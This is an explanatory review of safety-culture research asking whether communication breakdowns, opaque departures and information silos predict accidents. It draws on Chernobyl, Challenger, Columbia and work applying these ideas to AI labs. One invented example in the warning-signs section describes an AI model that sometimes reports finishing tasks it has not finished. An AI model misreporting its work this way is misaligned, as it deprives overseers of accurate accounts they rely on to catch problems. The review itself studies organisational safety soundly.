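# Do Internal Communication Breakdowns Predict Safety Failures? Evidence from High-Risk Industries, Technology Companies and AI Labs

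## Safety culture, leading indicators and the three warning signs

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats hazards when safety competes with other goals, such as output, cost or a launch date. The idea comes from nuclear power and has since spread to aviation, chemicals, railways and hospitals. It also applies to AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of its appeal rests on the hope that safety culture deteriorates before an accident and that an attentive observer could notice in time. Those who hold this hope often point to three warning signs: news of a hazard does not reach those who could act on it, people in safety posts leave or move without explanation, and teams do not share what they know. Whether these signs predict failures is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer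 partly because they appear so often in accident reports.

### Where the term came from

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, blew up during a test. Four months later Soviet scientists gave their account of the accident at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The agency's advisory group on nuclear safety, INSAG, then wrote a summary report that called for a "nuclear safety culture" at every operating plant, which was the first use of the term. Investigators for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already expressed the idea behind it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when they concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety "are not hardware problems, they are management problems".

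The 1986 report followed the Soviet account, which put almost all the blame on the operators. INSAG revised that judgement in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which showed that important safety information had been lost or never shared. The reactor's control rods had a design flaw. Each had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons, so when a fully withdrawn rod dropped back in, it briefly raised the reactivity in the lower part of the core. An emergency shutdown could therefore make things worse at first. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania noticed this effect in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants with reactors of the same type and promised design changes, but he made none, and the plants never adopted the operating precautions he recommended. Apparently everyone forgot about it. The Chernobyl operators also did not know what had caused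 a 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type in Leningrad, because the organisations running the plants did not exchange such information.

By then INSAG had defined safety culture, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues at a nuclear plant "receive the attention warranted by their significance". INSAG acknowledged that attitudes are intangible but argued that they have tangible effects, which an assessor can use as indicators, and it supplied well over a hundred questions for the purpose. It gave communication a prominent place from the start. Good staff, it said, obtain information from others, pass it on, and report the results of their work, whether routine or unusual.

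Nobody had shown that any of this made plants safer. In the NRC's *Safety Culture*, a 2002 survey of the research, J. N. Sorensen complained that INSAG had assumed the link between a good culture and safe operation. The indicators were plausible, but that did not establish cause and effect, and some other feature of an organisation might be a better indicator. INSAG had also given no rule for turning the answers to its questions into an overall verdict.

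Later writers have added more definitions of safety culture without agreeing on one. Ellis, Falkland and colleagues (2023) count more than 51 definitions and at least 220 surveys across industries in *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare*. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) is useful because it indicates when a safety culture can be judged. It describes a commitment by leaders and individuals to "emphasize safety over competing goals". That commitment is tested when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost, and careful behaviour without such a conflict is weak evidence of it.

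Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It refers to what staff say about safety priorities at one moment, usually in a survey. Griffin and Curcuruto trace the concept to Dov Zohar, who in 1980 described it as the unified picture that workers hold of safety in their organisation. Culture is supposed to be deeper and slower to change. Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, and studies that report findings about "safety culture" have often measured climate. Ellis and colleagues report the objection that questionnaires capture surface beliefs but miss the assumptions underneath. Also, where people are afraid to raise problems, some will be afraid to say so in a survey.

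### Why rare accidents send people looking for other measures

A count of failures that have already happened, such as injuries or data breaches, is a lagging indicator. Lagging indicators are a poor way to judge the risk of the accidents that matter most, because a badly run plant can go decades without one. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, notes that a regulator can compute a meaningful fatality rate for a whole industry, and perhaps for a very large company. But a single site may go years without a death, and one death is then weak evidence of whether safety is getting worse. Hopkins suggests counting something more frequent that happens earlier in the chain, such as escapes of flammable material at a refinery. BP's Texas City refinery had several hundred of those in the year before its fatal explosion in 2005.

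The choice of frequent event matters, though. Companies have long tracked the Total Recordable Incident Rate (TRIR), the number of recordable injuries multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked. The Construction Safety Research Alliance (CSRA) analysed 17 years of this data in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* and found that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random and that TRIR has no discernible association with deaths.

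When a company has few injuries, its injury rate can be too imprecise to show whether it is safe or dangerous. In the CSRA's example, a company with 3 injuries in 350,000 hours has a rate of 1.71. But if injuries occur at random, a count of 3 is compatible (at the usual 95% level) with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 injuries over the same number of hours, and so with a true rate from 0.35 to 5.0.

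Even a precise injury rate would be a poor measure of explosion risk, since slips and falls have little to do with explosions. Hopkins cites Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, which had an impeccable injury record but managed its major hazards poorly before it exploded. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) describes the same pattern across industries where minor incidents have declined and levelled off but large fatal accidents still happen unexpectedly.

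This is why there is interest in leading indicators, which are measures that change before failures happen and so could give warning of them. British regulators, in guidance that Hopkins examines, use the term for at least two kinds of measure, the share of safety-critical alarms that staff test on schedule and the share that fail when tested. An alarm that fails in a real emergency counts as a lagging indicator. The same kind of fault can therefore be leading or lagging depending on how it is discovered, and this applies to communication faults too. For example, lost test results are a possible leading indicator if a lab discovers the losses by auditing its own reporting lines, but a lagging one if it discovers them through a post-mortem (the written account, after an incident, of what happened, why, and what will change).

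### The three warning signs

A *communication breakdown* occurs when someone in an organisation has safety-relevant information that the people who must act on it do not receive or understand. Suppose a tester at an AI lab finds that a new model sometimes reports that it has finished a task when it has not. She records this in her team's tracker, but her manager condenses forty findings into one slide and leaves hers out. The release committee reads "evaluations complete, no blockers", and the lab releases the model. This is a breakdown even though nobody lied. It would also be one if the slide had included the finding in jargon that no committee member understood.

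Researchers have names for several actions that might have saved the situation. The tester could have *spoken up* (also called *safety voice*) by raising a safety concern with colleagues or superiors. Her manager could have *escalated* the concern by passing it to someone with authority to stop or change the work. Both of these would have been *internal reports*. If she had gone to a regulator or another outsider, that would have been an *external allegation*.

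An *opaque personnel change* is a departure, dismissal, reassignment or team closure whose reasons and safety consequences nobody explains to staff or outsiders. Suppose the head of a team that can veto releases leaves. In a message to all staff, the company thanks him and says that his group will now "work more closely with product", but doesn't explain whether he left because of a dispute over a release or who now holds the veto. The warning sign is the lack of explanation, since people leave jobs for many reasons. The company may have to keep some of those reasons confidential, but it can still say who holds the veto. In guidance drawn up with the nuclear industry, the NRC expects managers who plan a change of leadership or structure to evaluate and communicate its effects on safety, including whether it will make staff less willing to raise concerns.

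An *information silo* is a team or unit whose knowledge does not regularly reach others that need it. Suppose one group at a lab tests a chatbot and another tests a coding assistant, and each keeps its own list of odd failures. Each list looks like a few flukes, but anyone who read both would notice that the failures began in the same week, after a change to the training data that both products share. No message went missing, because nobody ever had a reason to send one. A silo is a lasting arrangement that is likely to produce communication breakdowns. It may also be deliberate. Labs restrict access to some work to keep secrets from thieves and competitors, so the restrictions prove little unless one also checks what information needs to get through. In 1991 the IAEA already wanted nuclear research organisations to have a way to bring relevant safety findings to those accountable for safety,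 promptly and with due emphasis.

### Cause, symptom or predictor

People who cite a breakdown as evidence about safety may mean any of three things by it, and they often switch between these meanings.

They may mean that the breakdown *caused* the accident. In the invented case of the tester, this means that the committee would have held the model back if it had seen her finding, and that no harm would have followed. Such claims are rarely certain because they are about what would have happened otherwise. At Chernobyl, the warning about the control rods did reach other plants in some form, but the precautions were still not put into practice, so better communication alone might not have prevented the accident.

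Or they may mean that the breakdown was a symptom of a deteriorating culture. Perhaps the lab's leaders had made clear that the launch date would not move. Managers then stopped passing on bad news and, for the same reason, halved the testing time, and the shorter testing failed to prevent the accident. In that case, a better slide would not have prevented it either. NRC inspectors routinely face this problem. The NRC's *Inspection Manual* warns that a particular deficiency "may or may not be the result of a weak safety culture", and tells assessors to judge independently, for each deficiency, whether weak culture played a causal or contributing role.

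The weakest claim is that breakdowns are a *predictor*, meaning that organisations that have them go on to fail more often than organisations that do not. This could be true even if breakdowns do not cause failures. Very fast growth, for instance, could produce both lost messages and technical failures in a company whose people care about safety as much as they ever did. A breakdown can also cause a failure without being a useful predictor of it. A message that goes astray an hour before an explosion may well have caused it, but leaves no one time to act.

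Some uses of communication breakdowns as a warning sign require that they cause accidents, while others require only that they predict them. A lab that hopes to prevent accidents by improving its reporting lines needs breakdowns to be a cause. A regulator choosing where to send inspectors needs only a predictor, at least at first. Once labs learn that the regulator is watching for breakdowns, they have a reason to make their communication look better. If breakdowns are only a symptom, labs can do this while the underlying problems get worse.

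### Three tests for a warning sign

A warning sign has to come before the failure it predicts, and much of the evidence cannot show that it did. After an accident, staff grow bitter, managers resign and investigators look for unanswered memos. A survey taken in the same year as a run of failures may therefore reflect their effects. To address this, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, compared survey answers from US nuclear plants with the plants' performance in the same period and a year later. Only the comparison with later performance can show whether the answers predicted it.

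**Is the sign rarer in organisations that do not fail?** Hopkins, citing earlier work by Barry Turner, writes that warning signs preceded virtually every major accident. That may be true, but it does little to answer this question, because nobody writes a long report on the communications of a plant that had no accident.

How well blocked warnings predict accidents depends on how common they are at plants that don't have accidents, which accident reports don't cover. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 plants will have a serious accident in the next few years, and that 9 of those 10 have blocked warnings. If 60% of the other 990 have them too, then 603 plants have blocked warnings, and about 1.5% of them will have an accident, compared with 1% of all plants, so an inspector who finds blocked warnings learns almost nothing. If only 10% of the other 990 have them, then 108 plants have blocked warnings,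 and about 8% of them will have an accident.

Chernobyl does poorly on this test. A Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA reprinted in 1992, cited psychological research that found the plant's staff "no better, but no worse" than staff elsewhere, and INSAG assumed that Chernobyl's working practices were typical of Soviet plants. A sign that all the plants shared could not have been used to predict which one would explode, though it might have helped distinguish the Soviet industry from a safer one abroad. The test's result can therefore depend on which plants or industries are compared.

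**Does the sign add anything to the record of past performance?** Plants that leak a lot this year will probably leak a lot next year, and their workers will probably complain about management. The complaints would then correlate with next year's leaks, but they wouldn't improve the forecast of a regulator who already had this year's leak count. The fair test is to forecast failures from the past record alone, then add the sign and see whether the forecast improves. The past record used must also be a reasonable predictor of the failures in question. Injury rates have no discernible link with deaths, so a communication survey could forecast fatal accidents better than an injury rate does and still forecast them poorly.

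All three tests require counting failures, and the safest industries have few. Morrow and colleagues note that accidents in nuclear power are so rare that researchers and regulators use lesser events instead, such as unplanned shutdowns. But a sign that predicts shutdowns may not predict a meltdown. AI labs are also hard to test because they have short histories and there are only a few of them to compare.

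## Theories of how information stops flowing before an accident

People who treat blocked communication as a warning sign usually rely, knowingly or not, on one of a few sociological theories about why work continues even though somebody knows about a hazard. Some theories hold that the information never reaches the right person, while another holds that it reaches everyone and they get used to it. Each theory implies different warning signs, so an observer using the wrong one could examine an organisation heading for disaster and find nothing wrong.

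### Turner: scattered warnings

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, gave the earliest of these accounts in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) reports that he worked from 84 British government accident inquiry reports published over eleven years. Turner concluded that disasters are rarely sudden. An organisation starts out with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. During what he called the *incubation period*, which often lasts years, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate while people overlook or misread them. Eventually a trigger, perhaps a small mistake, combines with the accumulated faults to cause the disaster. Turner thought the last mistake relatively unimportant, because one person's error can rarely do so much damage without the resources of a large organisation behind it.

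*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on Turner's work, sets out four groups of reasons he gave for why nobody notices the danger before an accident. First, people hold rigid beliefs about where the danger lies, so they concentrate on a "decoy" problem that hides a bigger one, or dismiss complaints from outsiders. Second, information is hard to handle when the situation is complex and noisy. Third, rules fall out of date, and people break them without anyone remarking on it. Fourth, people are reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down a danger as it emerges. Choo adds that even when the relevant information is available, it may be buried under irrelevant material or reach someone who can't put the pieces together.

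Choo's account of the months before the attacks of 11 September 2001 fits the pattern. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to several colleagues that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to the United States for flight training. In August the bureau's Minneapolis office detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student in Minnesota whom agents suspected of involvement in a hijacking plot. Intelligence agencies also had information linking one of bin Laden's associates to plans to use aircraft as weapons. But officials generally expected an attack overseas and interpreted the information they received accordingly.

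If Turner is right, someone who inspected an organisation during the incubation period would find complaints and oddities scattered among many people, and rules that everyone quietly ignores. But the theory defines this period by what people fail to notice, and staff can't report unnoticed problems in a survey. An outsider would have to collect the signs and know which of them belong together, which is far easier after an accident. Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers harshly in hindsight. He also suggested that organisations coordinate their decision-makers by getting them to "agree that they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration". If so, every working organisation discards some warnings, and finding a few discarded ones is weak evidence that a particular organisation is in danger.

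### Vaughan: warnings that people get used to

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven, because rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed. A presidential commission found that NASA managers had gone ahead despite objections from contractor engineers, who feared the effect of the cold, and had not told their superiors about the dispute. The sociologist Diane Vaughan shared the commission's view when she began studying the launch as a case of misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) explains how the archives changed her mind, as she repeatedly found that actions she had thought broke NASA's rules in fact followed them. In 1985, for instance, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters and then waived it before each remaining flight that year. The commission took "waived" to mean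 "ignored", but NASA's rules required an extra review under the constraint, and the waiver was the signed record of an exception that managers granted after that review.

Vaughan's explanation has three parts, of which the best known is the *normalization of deviance*. After a flight, engineers would find damage to an O-ring and treat it as a sign of danger. They analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate that much damage, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. After the shuttle flew again and came back, their limit became the precedent for the next decision, and they repeated the process when they found worse damage. Managers and engineers did this together, and the engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves drawn up the earlier assessments.

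The second part, which she calls the *culture of production*, explains why they kept going. NASA's budget depended on flying often, and engineers learn in training and at work to see compromises between cost, schedule and safety as normal. One manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes, because a booster whose parachute failed would sink and boosters were expensive, whereas "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings."

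*Structural secrecy*, the third part, is her term for the way division of labour and hierarchy hide information without anyone intending it. NASA reviewed each launch in four tiers. At the lowest, engineers argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. The top tier got two pages and ten minutes, with the ambiguous and contradictory data left out. Outside safety regulators inspected only occasionally and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious. Familiar wording also weakened warnings. When the contractor's engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote in 1985 of a possible "catastrophe", he was using the label of an official category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts.

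Everyone concerned knew about the O-ring damage, but they did not all understand how much it mattered. An observer at NASA in 1985 would have found open discussion, complete paperwork and hardly anyone who looked silenced. The visible signs would have been a limit for acceptable damage that kept rising without a redesign, and summaries that left out more of the doubts at each level of management. An auditor could look for both signs in documents before an accident. But the limit would also rise if engineers had learned, correctly, that a part was sturdier than they had feared, and the documents alone may not show which is happening.

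Boisjoly, who had fought hardest against the launch, disliked Vaughan's theory. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her when he read her manuscript. His objection has merit, because if structure and culture settle the outcome, it is unclear what his protest could have achieved, and therefore what anyone gains by encouraging people to protest.

One later accident seems to support the theory. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the investigators' report on the 2003 breakup of the shuttle Columbia echoed the findings on Challenger. One would expect this if NASA had left the structure in place. However, the support is weaker than it looks because Vaughan took part in the Columbia investigation.

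Her criticism of the Challenger commission applies to accident reports in general. Fifteen working engineers joined the teleconference on the eve of the launch, but the commission called only the seven who opposed launching to testify. Its staff also condensed 160 long interviews into briefings for the commissioners, so the commission had its own structural secrecy problem. A reader of its report would think the warning was clearer, and the engineers more united, than they were.

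### Westrum: what happens to bad news

Ron Westrum, another American sociologist, proposed in 1988 to classify organisations by how they handle information, above all unwelcome information. In his theory, leaders set the pattern, because staff learn what their leaders care about by watching whom they reward, then adjust what information they pass on.

In a *pathological* organisation, leaders care about their own power, so people hoard information or use it against rivals, and those who bring bad news suffer for it. In a *bureaucratic* one, leaders care about rules and departmental territory. Messengers aren't punished, but little is done with their news, and it moves through standard channels even when those are too slow. In a *generative* organisation, leaders care about the mission, and people take information to whoever needs it, even across departmental lines. McGill's *DevOps and the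 Importance of Culture*, a guide for software teams, describes messengers in the three types as shot, neglected and trained, respectively, and "bridging" between groups as discouraged, tolerated and encouraged, so the typology also covers information silos.

Westrum also ranked six ways an organisation can respond to a sign of trouble: suppress the news, treat the problem as an isolated case, put a good face on it, repair the fault where it appeared, repair it everywhere it might occur, or investigate what caused it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) includes Silicon Valley Bank among its examples of a "no bad news" culture. The bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio, and then changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at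 a loss and collapsed in a run on its deposits. The case suggests that Westrum's list is incomplete, because the bad news reached people whose job was to act on it, and they changed the model that had produced it.

Westrum's theory is the easiest of these to apply by observation, because organisations receive small pieces of bad news every week and an observer can see how they treat the people who bring it without waiting for a disaster or near miss. The evidence that this treatment predicts safety is limited. Westrum relied partly on a comparison of hospital departments in which staff reported more errors where nursing supervisors were more open, with a tenfold difference between the extremes. He recognised that the open departments were probably reporting more of their errors rather than making more. A high count of reported errors can therefore be a good sign, which makes the count hard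 to use as a safety indicator. He also acknowledged that there was little proof that patients did better. One study of intensive care units had found that cooperation was associated with lower mortality, but a follow-up did not support the finding.

The typology can also be circular. If an analyst calls an organisation pathological because it mishandled information before a disaster, the label only redescribes the disaster. Analysts can use the typology to predict accidents only if they classify organisations beforehand.

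### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, took the opposite approach and studied organisations that seemed to be doing well. A *high-reliability organisation* (HRO) runs hazardous operations with far fewer serious accidents than expected. The group's main examples were aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants.

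*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes daily work on aircraft carriers as surprisingly flexible. The researchers had expected a stream of formal orders and salutes, because a carrier has a steep hierarchy on paper. The work has to be flexible because flight operations on a modern carrier are so complex that no one on or off the ship can know every task. The work depends on many small groups that stay in constant contact, and even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking permission.

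Crews also turned over fast. The researchers saw this as a paradox, because newcomers make mistakes, but the navy trained people continuously, and those who rotated between ships carried lessons with them. High turnover doesn't show that an organisation is managing safety less well, at least where it plans for departures and everybody knows why people leave. Opaque personnel changes, one of the three warning signs, lack that planning and explanation.

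Organisational scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the HRO research into five principles. The first is *preoccupation with failure* (treating small faults and near misses as information about the whole system). The others are *reluctance to simplify* what one is told, *sensitivity to operations* (keeping up with what is happening on the front line), *commitment to resilience* (preparing to contain errors that get through), and *deference to expertise* (letting whoever knows most decide in a crisis, whatever their rank).

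People preoccupied with failure would have counted each eroded O-ring as a near miss, whereas NASA came to treat each safe return as reassurance. People reluctant to simplify would have objected to reducing a day's argument to a two-page summary. It is impossible to know whether this would have saved Challenger, but an observer can look for a steady flow of reports about minor problems, and for junior staff who sometimes stop the work and don't regret it. If the theory is right, an organisation where neither ever happens is in more danger than its safety record suggests.

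### Successes without failures, failures without successes

The Berkeley group chose organisations because they had succeeded. Nobody knows how many others had the same habits and still suffered a bad accident. Turner instead relied on accident investigations, which the American sociologist Charles Perrow called "left censored" because they leave out similar systems that did not fail.

Even if blocked communication is common in the failures one literature studies and rare in the successes the other studies, we can't attribute the difference in outcomes to communication. The failures come from British accident inquiries and the successes from American aircraft carriers, which differ in many other ways.

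*Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original research on successful organisations covered only subunits, which may not represent the whole. On a carrier, for example, other units navigate, handle weapons, and house and feed six thousand people. *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe* is an essay by a practitioner who worked in nuclear maintenance and with carrier propulsion plants, neither of which the researchers observed. It questions whether five principles are "too many, too few or too general".

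The definition is also hard to apply, because "far fewer accidents than one would expect" requires an expected number, and when accidents are rare, a plant can seem reliable through luck. Suppose an ordinary plant has a serious accident once every 50 years on average. If accidents occur at random, about two-thirds of such plants will have none in any given 20 years, so a researcher who looked for plants with 20 years free of serious accidents would mostly find ordinary ones.

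Some writers avoid this by judging an organisation on its conduct. An article in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2003) discusses an American submarine whose sonar operator and control technician did not question their commanding officer, though their jobs required them to. According to the article, the culture went from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". A defender of HRO theory can accept that, and may say that reliability is something people have to keep achieving. That seems right, but it makes prediction harder. If the habits can vanish within hours, an inspector who finds them in the spring has learned rather little about whether they will still be there in the autumn.

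### Accidents that good communication does not prevent

Perrow's own theory, set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), is a more direct challenge, because it holds that some accidents happen even where communication is good. In an *interactively complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't follow. In a *tightly coupled* system, trouble spreads quickly and there is no slack in which to stop it. Choo's contrasting example is a large university, which is interactively complex but not tightly coupled, since staff can reschedule classes after a strike. Perrow thought that systems with both properties would inevitably, though rarely, have accidents in which several small failures combine in a way that nobody understands until it is too late. He called these *normal accidents* or *system accidents*.

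Communication can't prevent an accident of this kind when no one knows what the combination will do, even if everyone promptly and clearly passes on everything they know. Before such an accident, an observer would see complexity and tight coupling, and might also see excellent communication.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, took up the argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. He also set off a sabotage alarm, which sounded at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signalled pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. The base stopped the planes in time, but the danger had come from a warning that spread quickly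 and widely. Sagan also stressed that groups within organisations have their own interests and may hide near misses to escape blame. A new reporting system won't remove those causes of poor communication.

The HRO researchers did not deny Perrow's main point that accidents in these systems are normal. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that it seems "as well grounded in experience as in theory". They wanted to know why some organisations seemed to have so few accidents. They can also answer that small failures must exist before they can combine, so people who report and repair them early leave fewer to interact, which would lower the risk without removing it.

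The other reply is that Perrow's theory explains only a minority of accidents, by his own account. In 1986 he wrote that most accidents in risky systems came from a major failure that someone could have prevented, and that only "a substantial minority" came from unexpected interactions. By 2004 he attributed the vast majority of disasters to organisational and ultimately sociocultural factors, and only a few to such interactions, which he called system accidents. Nick Pidgeon, who prepared the second edition of Turner's book, added that complexity and coupling are difficult to use in practice and probably not independent of each other. Perrow's objection still holds for some accidents, so a clean communication record is not proof that a complex system is safe.

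### When more communication hides the warning

Asking everyone to report everything can bury the warnings that matter. Turner found relevant facts hidden among irrelevant ones, and NASA tracked failure effects for about 60,000 shuttle parts under labels that no longer alarmed people. Kroll and colleagues say that a large amount of irrelevant and incorrect documentation can be worse than none. Fear of blame can make this worse. According to Risk&Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010), people who expect to be held to account tend to respond to warnings often but less meaningfully, though this at least offsets the opposite tendency to ignore them.

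Westrum's followers reply that his theory concerns the quality of information, not its volume. DORA's *Generative organizational culture* summarises his view that good information answers a question the receiver needs answered, arrives in time, and comes in a form the receiver can use. This is a fair answer, but it makes information flow harder to measure. Counts of reports, meetings and messages are the easiest measures to collect, but under this theory there is least reason to trust them, because an assessor can't judge whether a message answered the right question without knowing what the receiver needed.

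### Two attempts to apply the theories to AI

Two papers from 2026 apply these ideas to companies that build AI. Kroll and colleagues, who work at three American universities and Google, argue that AI developers are repeating mistakes that disaster researchers identified long ago. Their most useful argument is that a company can't copy another organisation's culture, because culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power. Culture affects safety by making some actions legitimate and others unthinkable, so a company can copy a safe organisation's reporting form without becoming any safer. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they say that engineers tend to treat culture as if it were an operating system that one could install.

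They give the example of an official critic, someone a company appoints to challenge its safety claims. If that person lacks independence, information, protection or influence, the company only appears to scrutinise its claims. They note that in experiments, appointing a devil's advocate has limited effects when the rest of the group regards the dissent as a formality. Permission to object isn't enough either. Unless the organisation has agreed beforehand that a certain kind of objection will settle the matter, staff must win the argument again each time, with a deadline approaching.

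Software companies already do something like this for reliability. In site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large online services running, a team sets an "error budget", the amount of failure it will tolerate. If a service uses up its budget, the team holds back new features. Leaders can usually overrule this, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a post-mortem. Kroll and colleagues caution that the system works because leaders have committed to it, and a company that loses money whenever its service is down has good reason to do so. Where the harm falls on outsiders, they think the commitment may have to come from regulation.

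The paper is less convincing as a description of AI companies. It matches each lesson from past disasters with a habit of the industry, such as safety reviews that cannot veto a release, and says that workers and experts will recognise the preconditions of disaster. That may be true, but the paper draws its lessons mainly from organisations that failed, and it does not estimate how common these habits are, either in AI companies or in organisations that have avoided disaster.

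Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's theory to AI labs and identify four mechanisms. *Production pressure* comes from competition between labs and between countries, and means that people who want to wait must justify waiting. *False assurance from prior success* grows with each model released without a catastrophe, which makes it harder to demand stricter tests of the next. *Structural secrecy* separates safety teams from the people who decide on releases. They consider *erosion of independent oversight* the most advanced of the four, because labs largely write the policies meant to restrain them, and largely judge their own compliance.

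Structural secrecy, the third mechanism, is the one that matters for communication inside labs, but the evidence for it is thin. Barkett and colleagues give it one paragraph. They say that safety researchers' concerns "may not reach or influence" release decisions, and that the findings of red teams (people who try to make a model misbehave before release) may lack the authority to change anything. For the second claim they cite two papers on red-teaming methods. Their main evidence about the labs themselves is that several safety researchers left and said publicly that their companies were putting products first. This isn't clearly evidence of structural secrecy, because leaders may have heard the researchers' warnings and chosen the product anyway.

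Perrow used the 1979 Three Mile Island accident as his model of a system accident, in which operators faced a combination of failures that nobody could have understood in time. Barkett and colleagues present it as a case of structural secrecy, in which safety-relevant information existed but never reached the people who could act on it. They call the two readings complementary, which may be right. But if the same accident can illustrate both theories, it does little to support one over the other.

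The paper concedes much of this. It uses these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they show how the mechanisms work, "not how often they end in failure". It also cautions that "consistency is not proof" in the case of the labs, since the same departures and policy changes would fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell the difference, it proposes coding each published revision of a lab's safety policy as stricter or looser and checking what preceded it. Changes that follow new safety findings would suggest learning, while rules that loosen after a competitor's release would suggest normalisation. This is a good test that anyone could begin with public documents, but it would reveal little about structural secrecy, because a published policy records what a lab decided and not who knew what when it decided.

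## What accident investigations found

People who say that blocked warnings precede disasters usually have particular accidents in mind. Official investigations are the best record of those accidents because investigators read old e-mails, interview the people involved and reconstruct meetings almost minute by minute. The reports on the space shuttle Columbia and BP's Texas City refinery describe two organisations in which many people knew about a hazard before it killed anyone. The warnings failed in different ways, and only the Columbia case looks much like a lost message.

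### Columbia: three requests for a photograph

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the leading edge of the shuttle's left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the hole and melted the wing from the inside. Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven. Nobody knew about the hole during the 16-day mission, although NASA could have asked the military to photograph the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains why NASA never got the pictures, drawing mostly on e-mails, logs and transcripts.

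Foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight. Engineers had once considered it a serious threat, but after many safe landings NASA treated the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large chunk from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters on another shuttle. Managers let the next mission fly, arguing in part that lost foam had never endangered a shuttle in 112 flights. Linda Ham, who attended the review where they made that argument, also chaired the team managing Columbia's mission. She reread the argument while Columbia was in orbit and told her boss that it "was lousy then and still is". Investigators concluded that she was worried mainly about the next launch, which NASA would have to delay if the argument failed.

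On 17 January, the engineers who study launch film noticed the strike. They had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and no camera had a clear view of the impact. Their chairman asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center, for pictures of the wing in orbit, and Hale agreed to look into it.

The Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers analysing the strike, made two more requests on 21 January. A contractor's manager phoned Lambert Austin, a senior NASA manager, to pass on the team's concerns. Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, e-mailed a manager in his own engineering department to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. Requests during a mission normally went to Ham's team, but Rocha's team had had little contact with those managers and felt more comfortable with its own chain of command.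 Going through the engineering department made the request look like something the engineers wanted but did not need.

By the morning of 22 January, both Hale and Austin had contacted the Defense Department, and military staff had begun to look for suitable equipment. Austin told Ham about this, and according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Ham then asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. None of them did, and she never asked the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

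The engineers heard there would be no pictures and assumed managers had considered and refused their request, but the refusal was partly a response to the earlier request from the film reviewers. A contractor's manager also told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what this meant, most shrugged. To prove they needed the pictures, the engineers had to show that the damage was serious, which they couldn't do without the pictures.

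Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day an official in mission operations offered to pursue the request through her own channels. He declined because he thought the managers would refuse again unless he had definitive data.

Meanwhile, the team estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater. Engineers had validated the model on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but the team estimated this piece of foam at 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this result because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small objects. They concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but stressed how uncertain the analysis was.

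They presented this on 24 January to Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room, and so many colleagues came that some stood in the hallway. An hour later McCormack gave Ham's team a spoken summary of the findings, without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but when Ham asked whether the damage would mean anything more than repairs after landing, he agreed that it would not. The official minutes of the meeting did not mention the foam strike.

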